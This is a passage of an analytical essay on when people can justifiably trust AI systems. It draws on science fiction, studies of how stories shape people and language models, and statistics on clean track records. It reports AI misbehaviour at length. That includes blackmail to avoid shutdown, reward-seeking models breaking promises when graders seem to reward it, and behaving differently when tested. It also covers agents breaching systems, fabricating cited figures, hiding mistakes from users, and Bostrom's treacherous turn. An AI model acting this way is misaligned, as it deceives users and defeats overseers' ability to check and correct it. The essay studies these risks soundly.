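### Conduct that nothing compelled

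The crew in *Alien* do not know that Ash, their science officer, is an android. He breaks quarantine to let an infected crewman back on board, which looks like compassion. Ripley, the ship's warrant officer, later finds that the company they work for has ordered Ash to bring the creature home and treat the crew as expendable. Ash is entirely predictable to the company, but he is Schneier's "double agent" to the crew, who are mistaken about whose aims he serves.

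In *Aliens*, Ripley recoils when she learns that Bishop, a member of her new expedition, is also an android. He tells her that the older models were unreliable and that he cannot harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. This is nearly Asimov's first law. It does not reassure her at all, and an android that meant to betray her would say the same thing.

Ripley changes her mind because of what Bishop does. He volunteers to crawl through a long pipe to call down a rescue ship. When Ripley reaches the landing platform with the child she has saved, the ship is gone, and she assumes he has abandoned them. He then flies into view, having taken off only because the platform was becoming unstable. He could have left safely, and each minute he stayed put him at risk, so staying was a costly signal in Kydd's sense. It also fits the dependability stage that Rempel, Holmes and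 Zanna describe. Goodwill theorists can also cite the film, since Ripley ends up relying on Bishop's concern for her as well as his design.

Ripley's earlier distrust was understandable but misdirected. Burke, the human representative of the company that sent Ash, is the member of the expedition who tries to have her killed. If she had learned from Ash to distrust employers instead of androids, she would have watched Burke.

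The narrator of *The Murderbot Diaries* is a security robot, part machine and part cloned tissue, that a company rents out to a team of scientists. It has secretly disabled its safeguard, a "governor module" designed to punish it for disobedience, and uses its freedom mostly to watch television serials. When the scientists discover this in *All Systems Red* (2017), they also learn that the robot once killed 57 people it was meant to protect. It explains that a cheap governor module had malfunctioned, and that it disabled the replacement so that this could not happen again.

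The incentives view implies that the scientists should now trust the robot less. Their leader, Mensah, sees that the discovery also changes what its past behaviour means. Suppose a scientist initially thinks the robot is equally likely to care about the team or not. Suppose also that a robot that cared would always come to the rescue, while one that did not would do so in only one emergency out of five unless the module forced it to. If the module was working, three rescues are no evidence either way, because both kinds of robot would have had to act. If the module was off, each rescue multiplies the odds that the robot cares by five, so three rescues raise them to 125 to 1.

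This reverses D'Cruz's example, in which a person with a perfect record turns out to have had no choice. The calculation assumes that an uncaring robot would have had no reason to act as if it cared. The scientists have to make this assumption, but readers don't, because the robot narrates the books and they can read its thoughts. The series gives the goodwill view its strongest support.

The scientists' trust also doesn't depend on the robot becoming more like them. In a Tor.com discussion, *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction, Fact, and Our Dreams for the Future* (2020), Wells said that she dislikes stories in which an AI wants to be human, because of what it would have to give up. The main obstacle to the robot's relationship with its clients is its legal status as equipment that a company can rent out. Murphy (2019), in *Emerging Legal and Policy Trends in Recent Robot Science Fiction*,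 counts the series among six works from 2013 to 2018 whose plots depend on a legal or policy question about robots.

### A bond used to deceive

In *Ex Machina*, a programmer called Caleb spends a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan, who wants him to judge whether a robot called Ava has a mind. During power cuts, which Ava says she causes, Nathan's cameras seem to be off, and she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. She draws pictures for Caleb, dresses up and talks about going on a date. Caleb reprograms the doors to let her out before Nathan tells him that the real test was whether Ava could use him to escape. She leaves, and Caleb remains locked inside.

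Caleb is right that Ava wants to get out, that Nathan will erase her if she stays, and that she will cooperate with any plan to free her. He is wrong only about what she will do once she no longer needs him, which he cannot observe beforehand. She also gives up nothing by being warm to him. An AI that loved him and one that just needed him to open a door would both have behaved this way, so her behaviour should hardly have changed his estimate of which she was.

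The film therefore supports the incentives view more strongly than the other works do. Ava's interests match Caleb's until the door opens, and after that nothing makes her keep cooperating with him. The film also shows a risk in the last step of the predictability view, in which a lowered guard allows a bond to form, because Caleb's bond with Ava forms first and lowers his guard. But Ava has good reason to distrust people, since Nathan built and discarded a series of robots before her. Caleb never offers her any protection that would last if he changed his mind.

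### Why a plot is weak evidence

In a story, the author decides whether trust was deserved. *Aliens* could have kept every line Bishop speaks and had him fly away without Ripley, and her suspicion would have looked wise. So stories can show that a pattern of trust is coherent, or that a theory has implications its supporters would not like, but not how often real machines behave like Bishop rather than Ash.

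Plots also favour reversals, because a computer that everyone trusts and that works for 30 years gives a writer little to write about. Cosmos' *Science fiction to blame for robots' bad reputation* reports Murphy's survey of fiction about computer vision, in which the technology mostly serves police, soldiers and surveillance. Murphy accepts that bad news is more entertaining, but notes that such fiction leaves out robot surgery, rescue robots and care for the elderly.

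Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of dominance, for instance, is that AI will give its owners power over others, and the matching fear is that AI will rise up against its owners. A more capable servant is more useful, but it also requires more trust, because its owner has more to lose if it stops obeying.

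Critics disagree about whether such stories help people think about real AI. Isabella Hermann (2021) argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience and not a forecast. Writers make machines humanlike and independent because plots need characters, and Hermann thinks these machines are better read as metaphors for human affairs. Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, goes further and asks whether fiction might be an especially bad way to think about AI. Many harms, such as biased automated decisions or the loss of privacy, have no humanlike culprit, and presenting them as uprisings makes them harder to see. Walton also criticizes the robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021). People in the novel worry that Klara's mind is a black box, but she constantly explains her feelings and reasons. She is hard to know in the way that people are, unlike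 a machine-learning model, whose numbers nobody can easily translate into reasons.

Walton's point about explanation applies to most of the works above. HAL, Bishop and Murderbot all have stable characters that a few scenes can convey, and a real system may not. The complaint about uprisings is less convincing than it once was, because developers have since seen AI agents blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Whether writers foresaw this behaviour or their stories helped to cause it is a separate question.

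### What fiction does to its audience

Films supply many people's mental images of AI. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) cites interviews with 22 people who attended a Go match between a human and a machine. When asked what they thought of AI, most described science-fiction films. This shows where their ideas came from, but not whether the films made them more or less trusting.

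S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2016) asked 379 older adults in the United States which robots they remembered from films and other media. Those who remembered more robots were less anxious about robots, and those who remembered sympathetic or humanlike ones had more positive attitudes. Attitude surveys like this one do not support the simple idea that frightening films make people afraid. They also cannot show whether the films shaped the attitudes, because people who already like robots may watch more films about them.

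Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) had 75 people interact with Telenoid, a pale robot with a humanlike face and stumps for limbs. Beforehand, some read a science-fiction story about the robot, some read an ordinary leaflet and some read nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie. Mara and Appel suggest that the story helped people make sense of something strange. The experiment shows that fiction can improve attitudes, but with about 25 people in each group and a story written for the purpose, it provides little evidence about the effect of a lifetime of films.

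Many robot stories encourage the belief that robots could have conscious minds, and two further studies changed this belief without using fiction. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people watched videos that made them more or less inclined to hold it. Those who became more inclined expected to feel more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff, and more of them chose to donate to a pro-robot organisation, but they also saw robots as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive.

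The other study, *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), suggests that such effects may disappear when people meet an actual robot. Researchers described a robot to participants as having more or less of a mind. In an online experiment, the description had a moderate to large effect on how much mind people saw in the robot. In a further experiment, 99 people met the robot in person, and the description made no detectable difference. The sample was large enough to reveal a medium-sized effect but not a small one. If fiction works in a similar way, it should matter most to people who have never used the technology.

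Fiction may have less influence now that so many people use chatbots, except that chatbots may themselves resemble the fiction. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, points out that companies have based chatbot personas on existing stories and have even trained chatbots on them. Fictional machines also have to talk so that other characters can deal with them, which reinforces people's tendency to treat fluent speech as a sign of intelligence. The novelist L. R. Lam adds that people may then believe a chatbot's answers without checking them. On this account, the main effect of fiction is over-trust, whereas critics of killer-robot films fear that it causes distrust. Singler does not blame science fiction for this, just as she does not blame religion when people find a god in a chatbot. Both Singler and Lam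 are offering interpretations, and neither measured whether readers and viewers of science fiction trust AI more or less than other people do.

### What stories do to language models

Language models learn from much of the same material as human audiences, including novels, film summaries and arguments about whether AI will turn on its makers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the worry that predictions of AI misbehavior could be self-fulfilling, because a model trained on text saying that powerful AI systems tend to misbehave might come to act that way. One remedy would be to remove such texts from the training data, but this would make the model less useful, particularly for safety research.

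*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. Their formats included research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film plots. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. The misaligned option would help an AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid oversight.

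| What the model had read | Misaligned choices in scenarios that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far greater effect than bad ones, and adding them worked better than removing discussion of AI. The difference shrank but persisted after the researchers trained the models to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples. Strangely, the model given bad examples throughout its training ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, although models given them only near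 the end of their initial training still behaved worse. The tests are limited because the models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two options is much simpler than acting.

Conventional fiction had little effect in these experiments. Tice and colleagues trained models on 5,219 texts based on out-of-copyright stories, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These models made many more misaligned choices than models trained on the documents. Most of the text in the stories is plot and scenery, and the AI characters rarely face the kind of decision that the test presents.

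Anthropic had more success with stories. In one of its tests, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model took the situation for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave, an expectation that probably came from science fiction. In a related test, where the model could sabotage research, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that it was falling back on a general idea of AI instead of the character Anthropic had trained.

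The researchers had a model write stories about AI characters who follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They narrated the character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. Training on such stories and a large set of documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

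Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of their stories matter, and any stories about kind AI systems might work equally well. The narrated reasons may explain why their stories succeeded where the rewritten classics failed, but the two teams also used different models and tests. The stories' success also does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories could improve a model whose bad behaviour had another cause. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) notes that the influence of storytelling is hard to separate from that of later safety training and the other kinds of text in a model's training data.

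Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Stories account for only part of this result, because Anthropic also changed other parts of its training and trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the test. In situations unlike those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models.

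OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* revisited Tice and colleagues' question. In most settings, documents about misbehaving AI improved the models' behaviour as much as documents about well-behaved AI did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply imitate the AI systems they read about. Perhaps both kinds of document make a model more familiar with the difference between good and bad conduct, which later training can use. The improvements were inconsistent in tests where models acted as agents and had opportunities to deceive.

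A model can also pick up habits from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate after an insult was below 1%.

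In these experiments, when helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly adopted the habit of the helpful characters, whom it resembled. So a villain like HAL may have less influence on a chatbot than a kind, competent human character with one serious flaw. If Ines were always polite to a model like the one in the insult experiment, she could use it for years, see a perfect record and have no warning of what it would do if she lost her temper.

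Texts about an AI's intended character can determine what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in how to behave, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about their intended character. This influence is easy to undo, however. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules even when it costs them money, and then on 8,192 decisions for which following the charter and maximising profit gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Repeating the experiment with 164 of the decisions changed to favour profit lowered the figure to 13%. The two models were almost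 indistinguishable in conversation, where both could describe the charter and both said they preferred following rules to making money.

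## Whether an AI system's record justifies predicting its behaviour

The two models trained on trading-ship decisions gave almost the same answers in conversation but acted differently when following a rule cost money. Most users see only a sample of what an AI system does. Ines has her agent's record and must decide which predictions it justifies.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the agent has tidied 100 folders without losing a record. By Laplace's rule, the chance that it will succeed with the next folder is 101/102, or about 99%. This is only a best guess, so if a failure would be serious, Ines also needs to know how much lower the true chance might be.

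Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If the agent fails at a rate f, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − f)^n. Ines can rule out any value of f that would have made her clean record very unlikely, and the usual cut-off is 5%. The highest rate she cannot rule out is therefore the one for which

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

After n runs without a failure, an evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. She needs 300 such runs to rule out rates above 1%, and about 30,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000.

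| Clean runs | Chance that the next run fails, by Laplace's rule | Highest failure rate not ruled out (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.0033% | 0.01% |

Checking is worthwhile for Ines only if the failure rate is above 2.5%. By Laplace's rule, she can stop after 39 clean jobs, but that record is also compatible with a failure rate of 7.5%. She needs about 120 clean jobs to rule out a rate above 2.5%.

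The number of clean runs a user needs to see before she can justifiably stop checking an AI system's work grows with the stakes. If a failure took up 5,000 hours of her time instead of 20, checking would be worthwhile until the failure rate fell below 1 in 10,000. At one job per working day, she would need about 120 years to collect enough clean runs to show that the rate was that low.

Under Laplace's rule, after n clean jobs, the chance that the next n will all be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is only slightly more than one half for large n. So a long clean record supports a confident forecast about the next job, but not about another run of the same length.

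Predicting an AI system's behaviour from its record requires four assumptions, each of which can fail: that the system stays the same, that future tasks resemble past ones, that the trials are independent, and that the system would behave the same way if nobody were testing it.

### When the developer updates the system

A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Ines's old count then describes a system that she no longer uses.

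*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much further training can change a model. The experiment planted a hidden habit in two language models, which sometimes called a tool under an attacker's control. At first they did so in at most 0.2% of cases. The models then went through ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The tool gave correct answers, so using it earned high scores. Although nobody had tampered with this later stage, the habit rose to between 40% and 98% of cases on tasks like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other tasks. At a rate of 0.2%, someone who ran 300 trials before this training would probably have seen nothing wrong.

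Training can also spread a trait that nobody planted, if the trait tends to accompany something that earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits in evolving populations. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the trait's average level = (covariance of trait and reward) / (average reward).

Suppose that half of an agent's attempts at a job skip the backup. These attempts are quicker, so 60% of them earn the reward, compared with 40% of those that make the backup. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share that skip the backup rises from 50% to 60% after one round and to 98% after ten, even though the scoring program doesn't check for backups. In a simulated learner simple enough for exact calculation, the equation tracked such traits closely.

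Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a mathematical toy model. In that model, reward-seeking always comes to dominate if training is varied enough, but the rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed.

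These are early steps towards predicting what an update will do. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they might deceive their developers, has accordingly put the study of training ahead of testing current models, because such tests cannot reveal what the next generation will do (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

### When the tasks change

In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. More trials with the coin in its usual place, however many, would have lengthened the agent's record without exposing the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions this case along with a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise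 which hospital took them.

A varied record can still include very few trials of the condition that matters. If only three of Ines's 300 clean jobs involved damaged files, she has only those three trials for predicting how the system will handle damaged files. The shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula, the failure rate on damaged files could still be as high as 63%. The engineers whose underwater vehicle went off course after its third obstacle had a similar gap in their evidence.

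### When many runs share a fault

Together, 10,000 customers can quickly collect 30,000 clean runs by doing three each, which no single customer could do. Pooling their records works only if the runs fail independently of one another. Copies of a model are identical, so whatever makes one fail will often make the rest fail too. A fault triggered by next year's tax forms would not appear in any of this year's 30,000 runs, but would cause thousands of failures in January.

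Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. Suppose the 30,000 runs fall into 100 clusters of 300, the runs within each cluster involve the same kind of file and the same software, and ρ is 0.1. The runs are then equivalent to only about 970 independent ones, and the highest failure rate that customers cannot rule out rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 320.

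OpenAI has published examples of faults that copies share. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol developed the same habit during training. When they summarised their progress to continue a long job, they added instructions to hide mistakes from the user. In another case, models working on separate training tasks used an internal software repository as a message board while they looked for missing files. Those runs were not independent, because the models were in contact with each other.

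Different models can also share traits. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing* describes a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers told one model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. This generally worked only if the two models had the same or closely matched starting points. If Ines gets a second agent to check the first, it would be better to choose one built on an unrelated model.

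### When a model can recognise a test

A model's test record is least useful for predicting its behaviour if the model behaves well because it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues looked for one form of this, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeker does what it expects the grader (whatever scores or monitors its work) to reward, instead of what its users or developers want. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that shares its developers' aims. Passing any number of tests that both would pass is therefore no evidence of which kind a model is, just as Murderbot's rescues would have been no evidence of its motives if its governor module had been working.

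The researchers got around this by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Finally, both copies received a coding job that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they could not finish the job without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these results from about 300 runs for each figure:

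| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Someone who had tested the late version only when honesty seemed advantageous would have seen it keep 91% of its promises, but it kept 13% when dishonesty seemed advantageous.

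The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, and in questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented EU law, while their preferences among those other parties changed much less.

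Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. They also tried it on two models that another organisation had trained to cheat on tests. In one, the preference for the grader was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15.

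The figures for o3 come from unfinished versions rather than a product, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Still, they show that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it has learned about its grader. Safety training might not remove this dependence, because a model that seeks reward and predicts its grader correctly makes no mistakes for the training to correct.

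AI systems sometimes behave worse when they are being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It learned to cheat on graded work but otherwise behaved no worse than ordinary Claude. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view, it did things it had otherwise refused to do. This model could have built up an excellent record with ordinary users.

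### Good behaviour that ends when a system becomes strong

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument against relying on a record in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines developers who keep an AI system confined, watch how it behaves and release it if it behaves well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system whose aims conflict with ours would gain from being free to pursue them.
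2. While the system is weak, open misbehaviour would lead people to shut it down or change it.
3. If it is intelligent enough to foresee this, it will cooperate while it is weak, as a system with good aims would.
4. Once it is strong enough to get its way, it has no further reason to cooperate.
5. Good behaviour while a system is weak therefore does not reveal which kind of system it is.

Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the change in behaviour when an AI system becomes smart enough to turn on people. He adds that smarter systems might in fact be safer until then, so people might see the record improve for years and conclude that greater intelligence makes a system safer.

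Laplace's rule doesn't help here because it assumes a constant failure rate. If Ines thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has hostile aims, and any such system would hide them, a million clean runs leave the chance at 10%. The incentives view also implies that a record shows what a party does under the incentives it has had so far.

The argument requires a system that has lasting aims, plans far ahead and conceals its intentions well from the moment it has any to conceal. Real systems may acquire these abilities gradually, and some would then probably try to deceive people before they were good at it. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions to hide mistakes, which were a clumsy attempt of this kind. Such early attempts make a turn without any warning less likely. But developers usually train a model not to repeat behaviour they have caught, and Højmark and colleagues point out that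 this training may only teach the model what graders are looking for.

Evidence could count against Bostrom's argument, even though the argument treats good behaviour as compatible with bad aims. Behaviour that a system would show whether its aims were good or bad cannot reveal which it has. But an experiment that changes what a model has learned about its grader can, and evidence about its training or internal workings might.

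In a milder version of the problem, the model has no hostile plan but has learned to satisfy graders. It then has nothing to guide it where there is no grader, so its good behaviour may lapse there even if it has nothing to gain from behaving badly.

### What the published cases add

In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its models, and in October it disclosed four more (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In the best-known case, which OpenAI had disclosed in July, agents in training got past internal controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to solve a test question. Anthropic said the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during testing.

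Some of the September cases began with ordinary requests. A user asked for the names of lakes larger than five square kilometres, with a citation from a web browser. The agent found the right answer by running code, then uploaded the file to the internet without asking the user, so that it would have a web page to cite. Another model, asked for earnings figures in a California county, used a private access key that someone had left exposed online. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had requested. An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own progress summaries, including instructions to ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI identified 27 such summaries.

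These cases show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI gave the same warning. Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of runs as well as the number of bad ones. Twenty-seven altered summaries, for example, would be alarming out of a thousand but very rare out of ten million.

The count of bad runs is also incomplete. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI did not present its September cases as a full list and acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. OpenAI added four cases in October, including two that it rated as critical but had not discovered or disclosed for months. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns* reports that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller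 found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site in May, about two months before the breach became known. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity, and neither side found evidence that it led to the later breach.

Undetected failures also weaken the evidence from apparently clean runs. If a user notices only a fraction d of all failures, n such runs rule out only failure rates above about 3/(nd). If Ines would notice only one lost record in five, her 300 clean jobs rule out failure rates above 5% rather than 1%.

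### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from reasoning

A clean record supports what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which is based on a system's behaviour, but not intrinsic trust, which is based on its reasoning. They argue that extrinsic trust is trust in an evaluation. It is justified only if systems that can't do what they are trusted to do would fail that evaluation, which is hard to ensure if models can recognise tests.

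Evidence for predicting an AI system's behaviour can come from three sources. Data from actual use cover realistic tasks, but nobody controls which tasks come up. A test set can examine whether the system upholds one contract, such as treating two groups of people equally, but resembles real use less closely. The third source is an expert's opinion, which helps people who could not evaluate the system themselves. They then have to trust the expert, who may lose nothing if the system fails.

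OpenAI's dealings with outside evaluators illustrate the difficulty of relying on experts. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in November the company reached agreements with four organisations. Apollo will send six people for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims the evaluators will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

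In early December, Apollo's Alex Meinke said publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and had limited the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen of OpenAI replied that Meinke had misrepresented the arrangement and that Apollo could request more access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Whoever is right, a customer who relies on Apollo's verdict depends on how much OpenAI lets Apollo see.

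### What reading a model's internals can add

If two models behave alike for different reasons, examining their internal activity could tell them apart. Suppose a scan finds nothing suspicious in 90% of models with good aims but in only 20% of reward-seekers. A clean scan then multiplies the odds that a model's aims are good by 4.5. Runs without misbehaviour don't change those odds, however many there are, if both kinds of model are equally likely to produce them.

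Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that it had been using that representation.

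Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. One part turns a snapshot of the activity into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Anthropic trains the two together, so descriptions score well if they carry enough information for the reconstruction. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, warns that the descriptions can still contain false claims. Dubach also reports that on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, the tool indicated that a model had registered that it was in an evaluation.

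A complete account of how models work is much further off. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, and later tried to match concepts with combinations of neurons. Different teams then produced different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" also responded to unrelated text. In October 2026, however, the company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models have one main function after all, as thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything*. But even with a list of what each neuron does, researchers would still be far from able to predict what the billions of connections between neurons will produce in a new situation.

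Evidence from inside a model can be useful even without a complete account of how the model works. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that by December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more practical problems. Anthropic used its translation tool in a pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. Dubach cautions, however, that auditors need to confirm repeated themes in the tool's descriptions independently before treating them as findings. Monitoring catches only some misbehaviour, so the absence of alarms is only modest evidence that a system is safe.

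Ines cannot inspect the agent's internal activity herself. She can learn about it only from an expert's report, so her own trust would still be extrinsic.

### Forecasting where a model will fail

An agent that sometimes fails can still be very useful if someone can tell in advance which jobs it will fail at. Suppose that Ines's agent fails in 2.5% of jobs, and that she loses an average of 30 minutes per job whether she checks everything or nothing. A forecasting tool flags the tenth of jobs it rates riskiest, which contains 80% of the failures. If she checks only those jobs, she loses an average of 9 minutes per job, 3 to checking and 6 to the failures she misses. If the tool did no better than chance, the flagged tenth would contain only a tenth of the failures, and her average loss would return to 30 minutes per job.

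Models can make forecasts about their own performance. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, before trying to answer a question, whether they would answer it correctly. On new kinds of task, the estimates were still partly informative but less well calibrated, so a model that estimated an 80% chance might no longer be right 80% of the time.

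Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rated the demands of each question on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or reasoning it requires. They used these ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. Their predictions were better than those of programs that had learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This is encouraging because a plain record is least useful for new tasks. But both studies forecast only whether an answer will be correct, and an agent can answer correctly while doing something it wasn't allowed to do, as the agent that uploaded a file about lakes without permission did.

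Developers can also forecast the results of some training. Yuchen (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested 13 language models and 10 training methods. Extrapolating the final change to a model's weights from a short early stretch of training preserved more than 96% of its reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster. According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), nearly all the improvement comes from one component of the change, which grows almost linearly during training. This helps developers predict how skilled a model will become overall, but not which tasks it will fail at or which other traits it will acquire.

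An AI system's good conduct may carry over to new tasks better than forecasts of its behaviour do. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small share of conversations to a model's usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Its results on health benchmarks improved even when the added conversations included none about health or science. The model also became harder to steer into harmful behaviour.

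If traits spread across subjects like this, Ines can take an agent's honesty about invoices as some evidence of its honesty about tax returns. But a model that had learned to satisfy graders might have improved on the same benchmarks. To find out which happened, OpenAI could give two copies of the model opposite information about what its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and see whether both stayed honest.

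## Whether people's trust matches how AI systems behave

People can easily trust an AI system more or less than its record justifies. Both mistakes are older than AI agents. Lee and See describe examples of each in *Trust in automation*. When the automatic navigation on a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

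### Calibration, resolution and specificity

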